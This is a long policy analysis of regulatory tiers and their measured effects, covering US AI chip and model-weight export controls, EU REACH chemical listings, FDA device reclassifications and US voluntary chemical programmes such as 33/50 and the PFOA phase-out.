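On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department set limits for AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence if its computing performance reached a set threshold and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but needed no licence because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

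A year later Commerce dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on a performance measure where the stricter treatment could start at 2,400. The H20 was far slower at calculation than Nvidia's best chips, but it had more and faster memory than the standard H100, which matters a lot when running a finished AI model. In April 2025 Commerce wrote to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. By July the government had said it would grant licences. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications for the much more powerful H200 case by case.

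Computers had exceeded their limit because the whole industry got faster, whereas Nvidia designed its chips to stay within the limit. The rules still had some effect, since Chinese buyers got a worse chip than they wanted. But any single measure leaves out something customers value, and manufacturers know better than officials what that is.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The bureau announced a rule on such remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that the old argument over who decides now involves more than two departments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)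 explains that data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned customers.

### Encryption and model weights

Software is harder to control than hardware because people can copy it. Commercial encryption was on the Munitions List until late 1996, when President Clinton moved it to the Commerce list. Exporters still needed licences for strong encryption until the government relaxed the rules in 2000. Meanwhile, a mathematician argued in court that his encryption code was speech and that the First Amendment therefore protected it from government licensing.

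The same argument has come up again over model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training and needs in order to run. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same measure with a different threshold. Published weights were exempt, and so were unpublished models less capable than the best published one. Unlike the computer rules, this second exemption would have raised the limit automatically as published models improved.

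Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the US AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so we don't know whether the rule would have worked.

Export controls nevertheless reached particular AI models the following year. On 1 July 2026, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Commerce was lifting controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that users could expect to regain access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off access and restore it later, so a mistaken decision to restrict or allow access is fairly easy to correct.

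Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. If officials decide after publication that a model belonged in a stricter tier, they can't retrieve the copies. Requiring a licence before publication would avoid this problem but raise a First Amendment question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

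## Statistical studies of what a change of tier did

Official records can't show what would have happened to a product if it had stayed in its old tier. To estimate that, researchers look at similar products that didn't move.

### How the comparison works

The EU's consumption of chromium compounds fell steeply after chromium trioxide went on the Candidate List in December 2010. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021) explains that the recession of 2009 and the weak years that followed could account for the fall just as well as the listing. The production statistics also group chromium with manganese, lead and copper compounds.

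A better test compares the listed substance with one that went through the same recession but was not listed. Suppose companies used 100 tonnes of one chemical before officials listed it and 50 tonnes afterwards, while use of a similar, unlisted chemical fell from 100 tonnes to 80. Use of the first chemical would presumably have fallen to 80 as well without the listing, so researchers attribute 30 tonnes of the 50-tonne fall to it. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. Use of the two chemicals can start at different levels, but it would have to follow the same trend if officials listed neither. Nobody can check that directly, so researchers compare the trends in the years before the listing. The comparison is much easier to believe if the two trends matched for a decade, and close to worthless if they were already diverging.

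This comparison can still mislead. Officials may have picked a product for a reason that also affects its future, such as companies already planning to give it up. Companies may also react before the official date, so that the "before" figures include part of the effect. The move may also affect the comparison group. If both chemicals start at 100 tonnes and companies switch 20 tonnes from the listed one to the unlisted one, the first falls to 80 and the second rises to 120. The calculation then gives a reduction of 40 tonnes, twice the real one.

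Comparing whole tiers is even less reliable, because the products were different to begin with. According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers American devices from 2008 to 2017, makers recalled devices with premarket approval at 2.74 times the rate of devices with 510(k) clearance. After nine years, the chance of a recall was 32% for devices with premarket approval and 12.6% for devices with 510(k) clearance. For the most serious recalls, the chances were 5.8% and 0.9%. Premarket approval appears to cause recalls only because the FDA requires it for the riskiest devices.

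### Chemical volumes in Sweden

Companies in Sweden must report every year how much of each chemical product they make or import. ECHA used these figures for 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. All 97 were on the Candidate List by 2016, and 36 had gone on to the Authorisation List. The other 61 served as the comparison group.

No single substance closely matches another, so ECHA used a weighted mixture of the comparison substances, with weights chosen so that the mixture tracked the volumes of the 36 before they changed tier. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards, which averaged −0.528 in natural logarithms. Since *e*^−0.528 is about 0.59, volumes were about 59% of what they would otherwise have been, a fall of 41%.

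The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3% to a fall of 64%. ECHA calls the finding strong, which seems overstated. By a rough calculation from the same figures, the 95% interval that most researchers report would run from a fall of 67% to a rise of 7%, which narrowly includes no effect. (ECHA's p-value of 0.042 fits that calculation if the test was only for a fall.) There probably was a fall, but the 41% estimate of its size is very uncertain.

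This average also counts every substance equally, however much of it companies use. If companies kept using 10,000 tonnes of one substance but cut another from 10 tonnes to 3.5, the method would give a fall of 41%, although total tonnage would have fallen by less than 0.1%. The reduction in health risk could be anywhere between those two figures, depending on which substance people were breathing in.

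ECHA checked the method. The two groups had similar trends before the moves, and when ECHA, as a test, dated each move three years too early, it found no effect, as it should have.

The 41% estimate covers only the extra effect of the second step, because the comparison substances also reached the Candidate List. The two steps together may have had a larger effect. But some companies may have replaced an Authorisation List substance with one that was only on the Candidate List, which would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. ECHA also points out that Swedish consumers may have kept buying imported goods made with the same substances.

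Some of the fall probably came before any ban took effect. For chromium trioxide, the ban on unauthorised use began in September 2017, after the Swedish figures end. Companies had a reason to act before the ban, since applying for permission cost an average of €200,000 per use, according to a survey of applicants that ECHA cites.

### Releases into water

ECHA's second comparison concerns the earlier step, when a substance joins the Candidate List and suppliers have to start disclosing it. Some 30,000 industrial sites report their pollution each year to a European register, and ECHA looked at what they released into water or sent for wastewater treatment between 2007 and 2017. Because the reporting was erratic and most pollutants had too few sites or years of data, ECHA could compare only three listed substances or groups with 14 other pollutants.

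The clearest result is for the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane. After the listing, its releases fell by about 66% relative to the combined releases of five other pollutants, which had closely matched its own until then. ECHA thinks it plausible that companies used less of the solvent because of the listing and the threat of an authorisation requirement.

The case is weaker than the Swedish one. ECHA's figures imply that releases of both the solvent and the mixture had already fallen by about two thirds between 2007 and 2011, before the solvent was listed. Something other than the listing was evidently reducing both, and it may have kept reducing releases of the solvent after it stopped reducing those of the mixture. More than a third of the mixture consists of benzo(g,h,i)perylene and fluoranthene, which come mainly from incomplete burning, so they are an odd comparison for a chemical that factories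 buy. The gap also opened a year before the listing, perhaps because companies usually get advance warning, or perhaps for a different reason.

The other two groups gave no reliable result. For octylphenols, no combination of the comparison pollutants could reproduce the erratic figures from before the listing. Releases of nonylphenols appeared to fall by 74%, but only from two years after the listing, and the estimate failed a placebo test. ECHA doesn't claim an effect for either group.

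### Which step makes companies stop

If disclosure alone achieves most of the reduction in use, the EU and the plating firms could avoid much of the authorisation procedure. The Danish EPA commissioned *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP* (2019) to find out. Consultants plotted the volumes that companies had reported in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden for all 43 entries then on the Authorisation List. They marked three dates on each plot: when officials first established the dangerous property (often through the EU's classification and labelling law, known as CLP), when the substance joined the Candidate List, and when it joined the Authorisation List.

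Volumes had fallen considerably, but the consultants could not say that any one step mattered most. The pattern differed between substances, countries and uses, and the steps often seemed to work together. The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the law from other influences. The Danish EPA also warns that Nordic countries have long pushed companies to replace hazardous substances, so falls elsewhere may have been smaller. The registers could also hide an effect in Denmark and Norway, where they cover only hazardous chemicals. A new classification may bring a substance into the register for the first time, so its recorded volume could rise just as companies begin to give it up.

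*Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (ECHA, 2020) reports a survey of companies about their reasons for replacing substances. ECHA contacted 554 companies and industry associations in 2019, and 96 companies answered. Restrictions made up 19% of the reasons given, authorisation 15%, customer demand and the companies' own sustainability policies 13% each, and financial benefits 2%. Companies could give several reasons, which overlapped. For example, some told ECHA that their sustainability policy consisted partly of getting rid of whatever appeared on the Candidate List.

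Among companies that had acted largely because of authorisation, 56% of the answers said that work started before the substance reached the Authorisation List, including 25% that said it started at Candidate listing. For restrictions, a third of the answers said that work started when officials announced that they intended to propose one. This is roughly what Segerson and Miceli's threat model predicts, since these companies were spending money to prepare for rules that didn't yet exist. But 30% of the answers on restrictions said that work started at the final decision, so many companies waited until they had to act.

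ECHA mainly surveyed companies that had applied for authorisation, along with their customers. Companies apply because they can't yet do without the substance, so the survey provides little information about those that quickly gave up a substance, closed a production line or moved it abroad. ECHA also suspects that some respondents were venting about the procedure and overstated its costs.

Companies did not always comply with binding restrictions. The EU restricts mercury in measuring devices, but ECHA cites an enforcement project in which 88.5% of 392 checks on such devices found a breach. Inspectors may well have targeted suspicious products, so the true rate was probably lower. Even so, with so many breaches, the restriction is unlikely to fully explain the volumes that companies report.

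### Which chemicals officials choose to list

All of these findings depend on which substances reached the lists. In February 2020, 144 of the 303 substances on the Candidate List had no producer or importer in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Trade in them had either stopped before the listing or never begun.

This looks like more than coincidence. In a comparison with all 22,425 registered substances, those with the strongest evidence of causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm had odds of listing 184 times higher than those with no such evidence. But the odds were about 520 times lower for a substance that every country in the area produced or imported than for one that no country produced or imported. They were also 46 times lower for a substance with no publications in the main toxicology journals than for a very well studied one.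 These figures compare the extremes of each scale, and the associations do not prove motive.

Governments may propose unused substances because listing them annoys the fewest companies. They may also want to close off a substance before anyone switches to it, as companies switched from trichloroethylene to perchloroethylene. Germany and Sweden, which have generally wanted stricter rules, proposed many of the unused substances, which gives the second explanation some support. The listing itself could also be why some substances were unused, if companies dropped them because of it and so never registered them.

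Claims that the authorisation requirement has succeeded are overstated. ECHA took the lack of applications for many substances on the Authorisation List as a sign that the requirement makes companies stop using them. But 36 of the 86 substances on the list in 2020 had no registered producer or importer, active or inactive, and listing a substance can't have reduced its use if nobody was using it beforehand.

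The Swedish estimate avoids the simplest form of this problem because it covers only substances that companies handled in Sweden. But if officials tend to list substances that companies can easily give up, the 41% is probably too high a forecast for a substance on which whole industries depend, such as chromium trioxide. Conversely, a comparison of volumes misses the benefit of a listing that stops companies from adopting a bad substitute, because the volume is zero both before and after.

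### Devices moved to a lighter class

The chemicals in these studies moved to a higher tier, and the best evidence on products that moved to a lower one comes from a single author, Rogers. Rogers compared American device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with types it had left alone, using patents, FDA submissions, injury reports and insurance claims. Figures here come from the December 2025 version of the study unless another date is given.

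Rogers studied twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses and artificial blood vessels, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and left out moves that companies had petitioned for. Patents on the petitioned devices jumped in the year of the announcement, and their long-run increase was more than double that for the devices the FDA moved on its own, presumably because companies petition when they already have something to sell. Including the petitioned devices would have counted inventions that prompted the petitions as effects of the lower class.

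Rogers used three comparison groups. The preferred group consists of device types with similar figures over the previous five years. The second consists of devices for similar ailments, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved. The third consists of types that the FDA moved to a lower class after 2015, which Rogers included because the agency eventually judged them suitable for the same treatment. The moved types and the preferred group showed no sign of diverging in the ten years before the moves.

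In the preferred comparison, patents rose by about 12 a year from a base of 8, or 140%, and FDA submissions rose by 3 a year from a base of just under one, or 315%. With the other two comparison groups, the estimated rise in patents was nearly 300%. Submissions jumped at once while patents grew gradually, as one would expect if companies first released products they had held back and then began inventing new ones. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least FDA experience and by 50% among those with the most.

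The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers are small. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, from one newcomer per device type every 14 years to one every two. Rogers matched patents to devices by keyword, which picked up some drugs and other related products. Counting only patents that clearly described a device made the rise in patents about a third smaller. Even so, a lighter class seems to have drawn in a good deal of new work that the Class III requirements had evidently been keeping out.

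Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. Most took place in 1996 and 1998, when the FDA stopped requiring 510(k) clearance for selected low-risk devices such as ventilator tubing, so ending the review probably mattered more than changing the class. Patents rose by about 60% in the preferred comparison, but that could be due to chance. The number of companies patenting in a device type for the first time rose by 72%, a more reliable result.

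Rogers reports that prices of outpatient procedures using these devices fell by 32%. That estimate is a change in the logarithm of price, and converting it as ECHA did gives a fall of 27%. Only 15 of the 56 device types could be matched to a procedure with two years of prices from before the change. Prices did not measurably change after moves from Class III to Class II, but only three of those 12 device types had price data.

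### Injuries after the moves

Rogers concludes that there was no consistent and statistically significant increase in severe injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II. In the preferred comparison, however, reports of patients going to hospital rose by about three a year for device types that had averaged one every four years, and the rise was statistically significant. The other two comparisons give almost the same increase with more uncertainty. Reports of deaths also rose in all three comparisons, but the rises were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

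The increase in reports could reflect wider use rather than more dangerous devices, since many more products were coming to market. Rogers couldn't calculate injuries per use to check this because so few of these device types had a matching procedure in the insurance data. An average over 12 device types can also hide a problem with one of them, like the balloon pump in Mooghali and colleagues' recall counts.

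After devices moved from Class II to the less regulated Class I, reports of patients going to hospital fell by 61–71% relative to what Rogers estimates would otherwise have happened, and deaths probably fell too. The share of device types with at least one new patent that mentioned safety roughly doubled. Rogers attributes these changes to liability, since makers lose the defence of FDA compliance when their devices move to Class I.

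Two findings support this. The improvement was greater at large companies, which have more to lose in court. When the FDA lifted the clearance requirement for more than 200 other Class II device types in 2015, most of their makers had already lost the legal defence through court rulings, and their safety record did not measurably change. New companies seem to have entered faster than in the 1990s, perhaps because the 2015 change cut their costs without adding to their legal risk.

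In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides on an earlier draft, Matthew Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, suspects a different problem. He points out that the FDA's database of injury reports was changing. Hospitals' reports entered it in 1991, distributors' in 1993 and manufacturers' in 1996, just as a large number of devices moved from Class II to Class I. The earlier years had few reports of any kind, so they are a poor guide to how the two groups would have compared later.

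The estimates support this worry. The estimated fall in hospitalisation reports is 1.8 a year, but the devices that moved had averaged only 0.14 a year beforehand, so their reports can't have fallen by that much. Instead, reports rose for both groups as the database grew, but rose less for the devices that had moved. That could be a real gain in safety, or it could be that manufacturers of the comparison devices had more to report once their reports counted.

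Rogers has since answered some of this. The 1996 change did not affect reports from sources other than manufacturers, and these also fell for the devices that had moved. Recalls fell by about half, starting some seven years after the moves, but recall data begin only in 2000, so they can't show how the two groups compared before the moves. Rogers also cites the lack of any change after 2015 as evidence against a reporting problem. This suggests that makers don't stop reporting when the FDA lifts a requirement, but it doesn't answer Fiedler, because the database wasn't expanding in the same way in 2015 and an error caused by the expansion wouldn't have appeared then. A safety gain from liability remains quite plausible, but its size is uncertain.

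### Old devices and the question of when to move them

Rogers also found that older device types did better on safety after moving to a lower class. Based on the fitted line, the share of injury reports that were serious tended to fall after a move from Class III to Class II for types older than about 30 years, and after a move from Class II to Class I for types older than about 63 years. More than 80% of the device types now in Class III are over 30 years old, and Rogers treats them as a large pool of candidates for a lower class.

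Age is a poor measure of what makers and officials have learned about how a device fails, although it is sensible to expect them to learn over time. The device types in the FDA's interim tier were very old by the time the agency decided their class, yet the evidence on them was still thin. Age doesn't distinguish a device with thirty years of good records from one with thirty years of none. The line for Class III is also based on few device types, and a language model supplied many of the introduction dates for devices in Class II.

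Fiedler raises a further difficulty with the whole comparison. The Class III devices that the FDA moved down are very different from those it kept, so their results are unlikely to apply to the rest. The FDA chose them because it thought lighter controls would be enough. If it chose well, that partly explains the lack of a clear safety problem, and an official who moved the remaining devices down because of that result would be abandoning the judgment that helped produce it. Fiedler also has some doubts about moves from Class II to Class I, and asks why the FDA originally put those devices in a different class from their supposed twins.

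### How the estimates changed between drafts

Rogers's paper has circulated since at least early 2023, and comparing its versions gives some idea of which results are solid. The table uses the drafts of February and November 2023 and the version of December 2025.

| Reported effect | February 2023 | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and submissions, Class III to II | +200% | +200% | +140% to +315% |
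| Procedure prices, Class III to II | −40% | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| New companies, Class II to I | +200% | +200% | +72% |
| Procedure prices, Class II to I | Not reported | −25% | −32% |
| Yearly benefit per device type | Over $22 million | $53 million | $53 million |

The rise in patents and submissions after moves from Class III to Class II appears in every draft. The 40% fall in prices was based on five device types and the bills of one university hospital system. Rogers still reported it in July 2023, when the estimated benefit had already risen to $53 million, but it was gone by November. The estimated fall in hospitalisations after moves from Class II to Class I shrank from 93–97% in the first of these drafts to 61–71% in the latest.

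Revisions like these are normal for a working paper and mostly made the claims more modest, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage. The benefit figure deserves particular caution because it depends on what a patent is worth to society. Fiedler questioned the assumption that companies' profits equal 20% of the market value of their new patents, and noted that the calculation left out changes in device quality other than injuries. In November 2023, Rogers suggested that moving every Class II device type down could be worth $132 billion a year. The latest version makes a much more careful proposal, based on age thresholds.

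### Moves that lack a comparison

All of Rogers's device types were established products moving to a lighter tier, so the results can't simply be reversed to predict the effect of moving a device up. A company that has already built a factory and trained its sales staff may stay in the market under stricter rules that would have kept it out at the start. If so, moving a device type up would remove fewer products than moving one down adds.

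Neither Rogers nor ECHA studied the effect of moving devices to a higher tier, and such a study would be hard to do. The FDA has made only six such decisions since 2013, and it tends to make them after a run of injuries, as it did with surgical mesh. Injuries that have reached an unusual peak often fall without any action, so almost any action taken then will appear to work. A researcher would need to compare these devices with others that had a similar run of injuries and that the FDA left alone, and there may be none.

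These studies include no estimate of this kind for export controls either. Congress put all commercial satellites back on the Munitions List at once in 1999, which left no American satellites to compare them with, so the fall in the American share of the world market is a before-and-after figure, like the one for chromium. The 2014 move back allows a better comparison, because hundreds of thousands of parts went to the Commerce list while sixteen technologies stayed on the Munitions List. A researcher could compare the sales of the two groups, allowing for officials' decision to keep the most sensitive items on the Munitions List. But that would measure only the cost of the controls, not whatever they kept from foreign armies.

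## Evaluations of voluntary programmes

ECHA and Rogers studied chemicals and devices that changed tier by law. Officials have also asked companies to cut releases of a chemical, or hand over data on it, without moving it to a stricter tier. Companies choose whether to join such programmes, so members may do better than non-members simply because they were better firms to begin with.

### The 33/50 programme

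In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and trichloroethylene. It wanted total releases to fall from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Each company chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it. The EPA could track progress because factories already had to report these releases every year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory.

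According to EPA (1999), only 1,294 of 10,167 eligible companies (13%) joined, but they included most of the biggest polluters and accounted for more than 60% of releases in 1988. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. By 1995 members had cut their releases by 64% and non-members by 40%.

The programme does not account for all of the 24-percentage-point difference, because the baseline is three years older than the programme and members were already ahead before EPA invited anyone. The table gives the average yearly fall in releases, calculated from EPA's totals.

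| | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Other companies | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| Difference | 7.2 points | 6.1 points |

The gap between the two groups did not widen after the programme began, so this comparison provides no evidence that joining made a difference. But two years is a short period for judging a trend, and EPA's campaign may also have influenced companies that never joined.

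Comparing chemicals instead of companies gives a more favourable result. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 15% and releases of the others on the register by 14%. Over the next five years they fell by 47% and 25%. Some of that difference comes from binding law, because the United States was phasing out ozone-depleting solvents under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Excluding the ozone depleters, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995, against 36% for chemicals outside the programme. Congress had also called for a wide set of binding standards on toxic air pollution in 1990, so companies had other reasons to cut releases (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2017, *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*). The National Academies concluded that EPA's evaluation could not separate the programme's effect from other influences.

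Earlier studies, which recorded membership company by company, found mixed results. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, recorded it factory by factory and found that releases fell significantly faster at member factories. The effect was weaker when they used company-level data, perhaps because those data count a company's inactive factories as members. Innes and Sam (2008) also found that the programme reduced pollution. Their explanation is that regulators scrutinised members less closely afterwards, which gave companies that expected this a reason to join. The programme probably caused some of the fall, but much less than EPA's headline figures suggest.

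Of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure, 186 missed their targets. Those 186 had promised to cut their releases by about half but cut them by only 14%, all of it by 1990, before the programme started. The other 593 cut theirs by 73%, far more than they had promised. The measure left out waste that a factory sent away to be recycled or burned for energy, so a factory could meet its target partly by changing where its waste went.

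### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes of good management practice. An accident at one chemical company can damage the reputation of the others and bring stricter rules for all of them, so each has an interest in how the others behave.

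In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme with those of other chemical companies. Members improved no faster, and by some measures more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox discusses three ways it can fail. Companies with poor records may join to improve their reputation, members may make less effort once they have joined, and outsiders may benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work.

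The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The association later required outside certification of members' management systems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox as having a direct role in improving the programme. Their 2000 study can't show whether certification worked, because its data predate the requirement. Certifying a management system confirms that a company has procedures, but doesn't confirm that it pollutes less.

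### The phase-out of PFOA

PFOA, a PFAS chemical, was present in the blood of most Americans. In January 2006 EPA asked eight companies, the main firms in the industry, to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts in their products, by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015 (EPA 2006). It also asked them to report progress publicly every October and to help develop common laboratory methods, so that their figures would be comparable.

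All eight companies joined the programme. Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis met the 2010 target, according to *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*, a report on interim results in the industrial safety magazine ISHN. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, all eight later told the agency that they had met the programme's goals. Most had stopped making and importing the chemicals.

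There is no comparison group, because almost every company that could have served as one was a member. The companies also supplied the figures themselves, and the baseline credited them with any cuts they had made since 2000. Still, an almost complete phase-out within nine years is unlikely to have happened by chance. It is much harder to say how much of it was due to the programme rather than to lawsuits, bad publicity or the fear of regulation.

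Companies that phased out PFOA continued to use other PFAS. By the time of the interim results, they had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals, and many of the replacements in use were PFAS with shorter carbon chains. EPA described these as generally less toxic and less likely to build up in the body, though still persistent. The EU now proposes to restrict them along with other PFAS.

In 2020 EPA adopted a rule requiring companies to notify it before they resume making or importing these chemicals. The rule protects companies that kept their voluntary commitments from competitors that made none.

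### Reporting schemes for nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, while a human hair is at least 80,000 nanometres wide. A familiar substance can behave differently at the nanoscale. For example, gold normally reacts with very little, but at this size it becomes highly reactive.

In the United States, a nanomaterial's regulatory tier depended on whether EPA considered it a new chemical. A company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but usually not before making one already on the agency's inventory. In January 2008 EPA decided that a nanomaterial was new only if its molecular identity was new, whatever its size. Nanoscale titanium dioxide therefore stayed in the lighter tier with ordinary titanium dioxide, despite potentially different risks, as GAO pointed out in 2010. Fullerenes, hollow spheres of carbon, counted as new.

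That month EPA also launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. It asked companies to submit their existing information within six months and invited them to sponsor new tests. Staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in testing. GAO reports later totals of 31 companies and 132 materials.

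EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) estimated that companies had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The estimate is rough because EPA compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue and a list of consumer products, which included some items outside the law's scope. When EPA counted chemicals instead of individual materials, about two thirds were missing. Very few submissions included toxicity studies, which EPA needed most.

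EPA nevertheless called the programme a success at its halfway point. It had learned what companies were selling and researching, and had found several that should have filed notices for carbon nanotubes or fullerenes. But it concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, argued in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that the results were far too limited to judge whether the materials were safe.

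Britain's scheme did worse. It ran from September 2006 to September 2008 and covered free nanomaterials, meaning those not enclosed in another material. The environment department had received 37 replies when it consulted on the idea (Defra, 2009), but the scheme itself drew 11 submissions, two of them from universities. It had nine by July 2007 and, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008), still had nine the following May.

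Compulsory schemes drew far more reports. In the first year of France's register, 933 companies and other organisations made 3,409 declarations, according to the Food Packaging Forum. France also counts distributors and professional users, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Britain's 11, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. But compulsory reporting did not guarantee good data. ANSES, the French agency that runs the register, received 52,000 reports between 2013 and 2017 and still described the reporting as inadequate. When California demanded data on carbon nanotubes, it received 22 responses and published the names of companies that had not replied.

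The United States made reporting mandatory through EPA (2017), a rule that took effect in August 2017, more than nine years after the voluntary programme began. The rule requires a one-time report on existing nanomaterials and a report on new forms before they are manufactured. In the meantime, the stricter tier gave EPA information about materials that counted as new. EPA has reviewed more than 160 notices for these materials since 2005, according to its *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, and has required some makers to run tests or protect their workers.

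### Chemicals and children's health

In December 2000 EPA announced the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program, a pilot covering 23 chemicals that researchers had found in human tissue, food, water or air. Manufacturers would sponsor a chemical and submit data on its hazards and on children's exposure. A panel of independent experts would review the data, and EPA would then decide whether it needed more. The process could run for up to three increasingly detailed rounds.

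Thirty-five companies and ten consortia sponsored 20 of the programme's 23 chemicals. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011) traced what happened to all 23.

| Outcome | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| No sponsor | 3 |
| Sponsor never submitted the first round of data | 5 |
| Data reviewed, but EPA never decided whether it needed more | 2 |
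| EPA asked for more data and did not get it | 7 |
| EPA had enough data | 6 |

EPA had not assessed the risks to children even for the six chemicals with enough data. It had chosen chemicals that already had plenty of data, hoping to move quickly, and left out phthalates and BPA, which were of more obvious concern in children's products. It set no firm deadlines, and the sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to complete the first round. EPA itself took almost three years to respond on one flame retardant.

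Some of the refusals had mitigating circumstances. Two of the chemicals without a sponsor were no longer in production, and the makers of two flame retardants declined further tests because they were giving up the products. The five sponsors that submitted nothing dropped out after EPA asked them to take over paying for the expert panels.

EPA had said it would consider compulsory testing for any chemical that nobody sponsored, but it never issued a test rule under the programme. Congress made compulsory testing easier in 2016 by allowing EPA to order tests without first writing a rule.

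### Which conditions made a difference

| Programme | Threat of binding rules | Companies involved | Numerical target | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Air standards on the way | Thousands, but about 500 caused two thirds of releases | Yes | Compulsory public reporting | Large fall, partly due to the programme |
| Responsible Care, early years | Weak | Many | No | None | Members improved no faster |
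| PFOA | Fairly strong | 8 | Yes | Public reports, common methods | Near-complete phase-out |
| US nanomaterials | Weak | Many | No | EPA review | About 10% of materials reported |
| British nanomaterials | Weak | Unknown | No | None | 11 submissions |
| Children's chemicals | Stated, never used | 35, plus 10 consortia | No | Expert panels | Enough data on 6 of 23 |

Of these conditions, a credible threat of law fits the results best. EPA's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* describes three years of negotiations for data, partly through enforceable agreements, before the PFOA programme began. In the children's programme the threat was mostly empty. To require tests, EPA had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people's exposure could be substantial, which is difficult without the data the tests would provide. In the 35 years to 2011, it required testing of about 200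 existing chemicals, out of roughly 84,000 on the market. A manufacturer could reasonably put the chance of a test rule near zero, and in Segerson and Miceli's threat model it would then spend almost nothing on the voluntary alternative. EPA did press for an enforceable agreement on one chemical, the flame retardant decaBDE, and its maker promised to take it off the market. But the makers of the two related flame retardants gave theirs up without that pressure, so even this case is ambiguous evidence that the threat worked.

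Having few producers clearly helped with PFOA, because the eight companies could watch one another. It was not enough in the children's programme, where each chemical had only a handful of sponsors and most still dropped out. The 33/50 programme managed with thousands of companies because EPA concentrated on the largest.

The two programmes that set a numerical target and a deadline did better than the four that did not. A target gives companies something to plan for and outsiders something to check, but companies have no reason to go beyond what it measures. Companies in the PFOA programme, for example, could meet their targets by replacing PFOA with other PFAS.

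Outside checking fits the results least well, and compulsory reporting may matter more than a voluntary code's own checks. The children's programme had the most thorough review of the six, but its independent experts could only point out missing data, which sponsors were free not to supply. 33/50 had no auditors, but its members had to publish their figures. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used the same compulsory data to study 33/50, partly because other researchers had found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased.

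The programmes also differ in what officials asked for. In 33/50 and the PFOA programme, EPA asked for reductions in chemicals it already considered dangerous. For nanomaterials and the children's chemicals, the danger was uncertain, and officials asked companies for evidence that could put their own products in a stricter tier. Figueroa and colleagues' model predicts that few companies will volunteer such evidence. This suggests that voluntary codes are poorly suited to settling a disputed risk class, though six programmes are too few to separate this explanation from the others.

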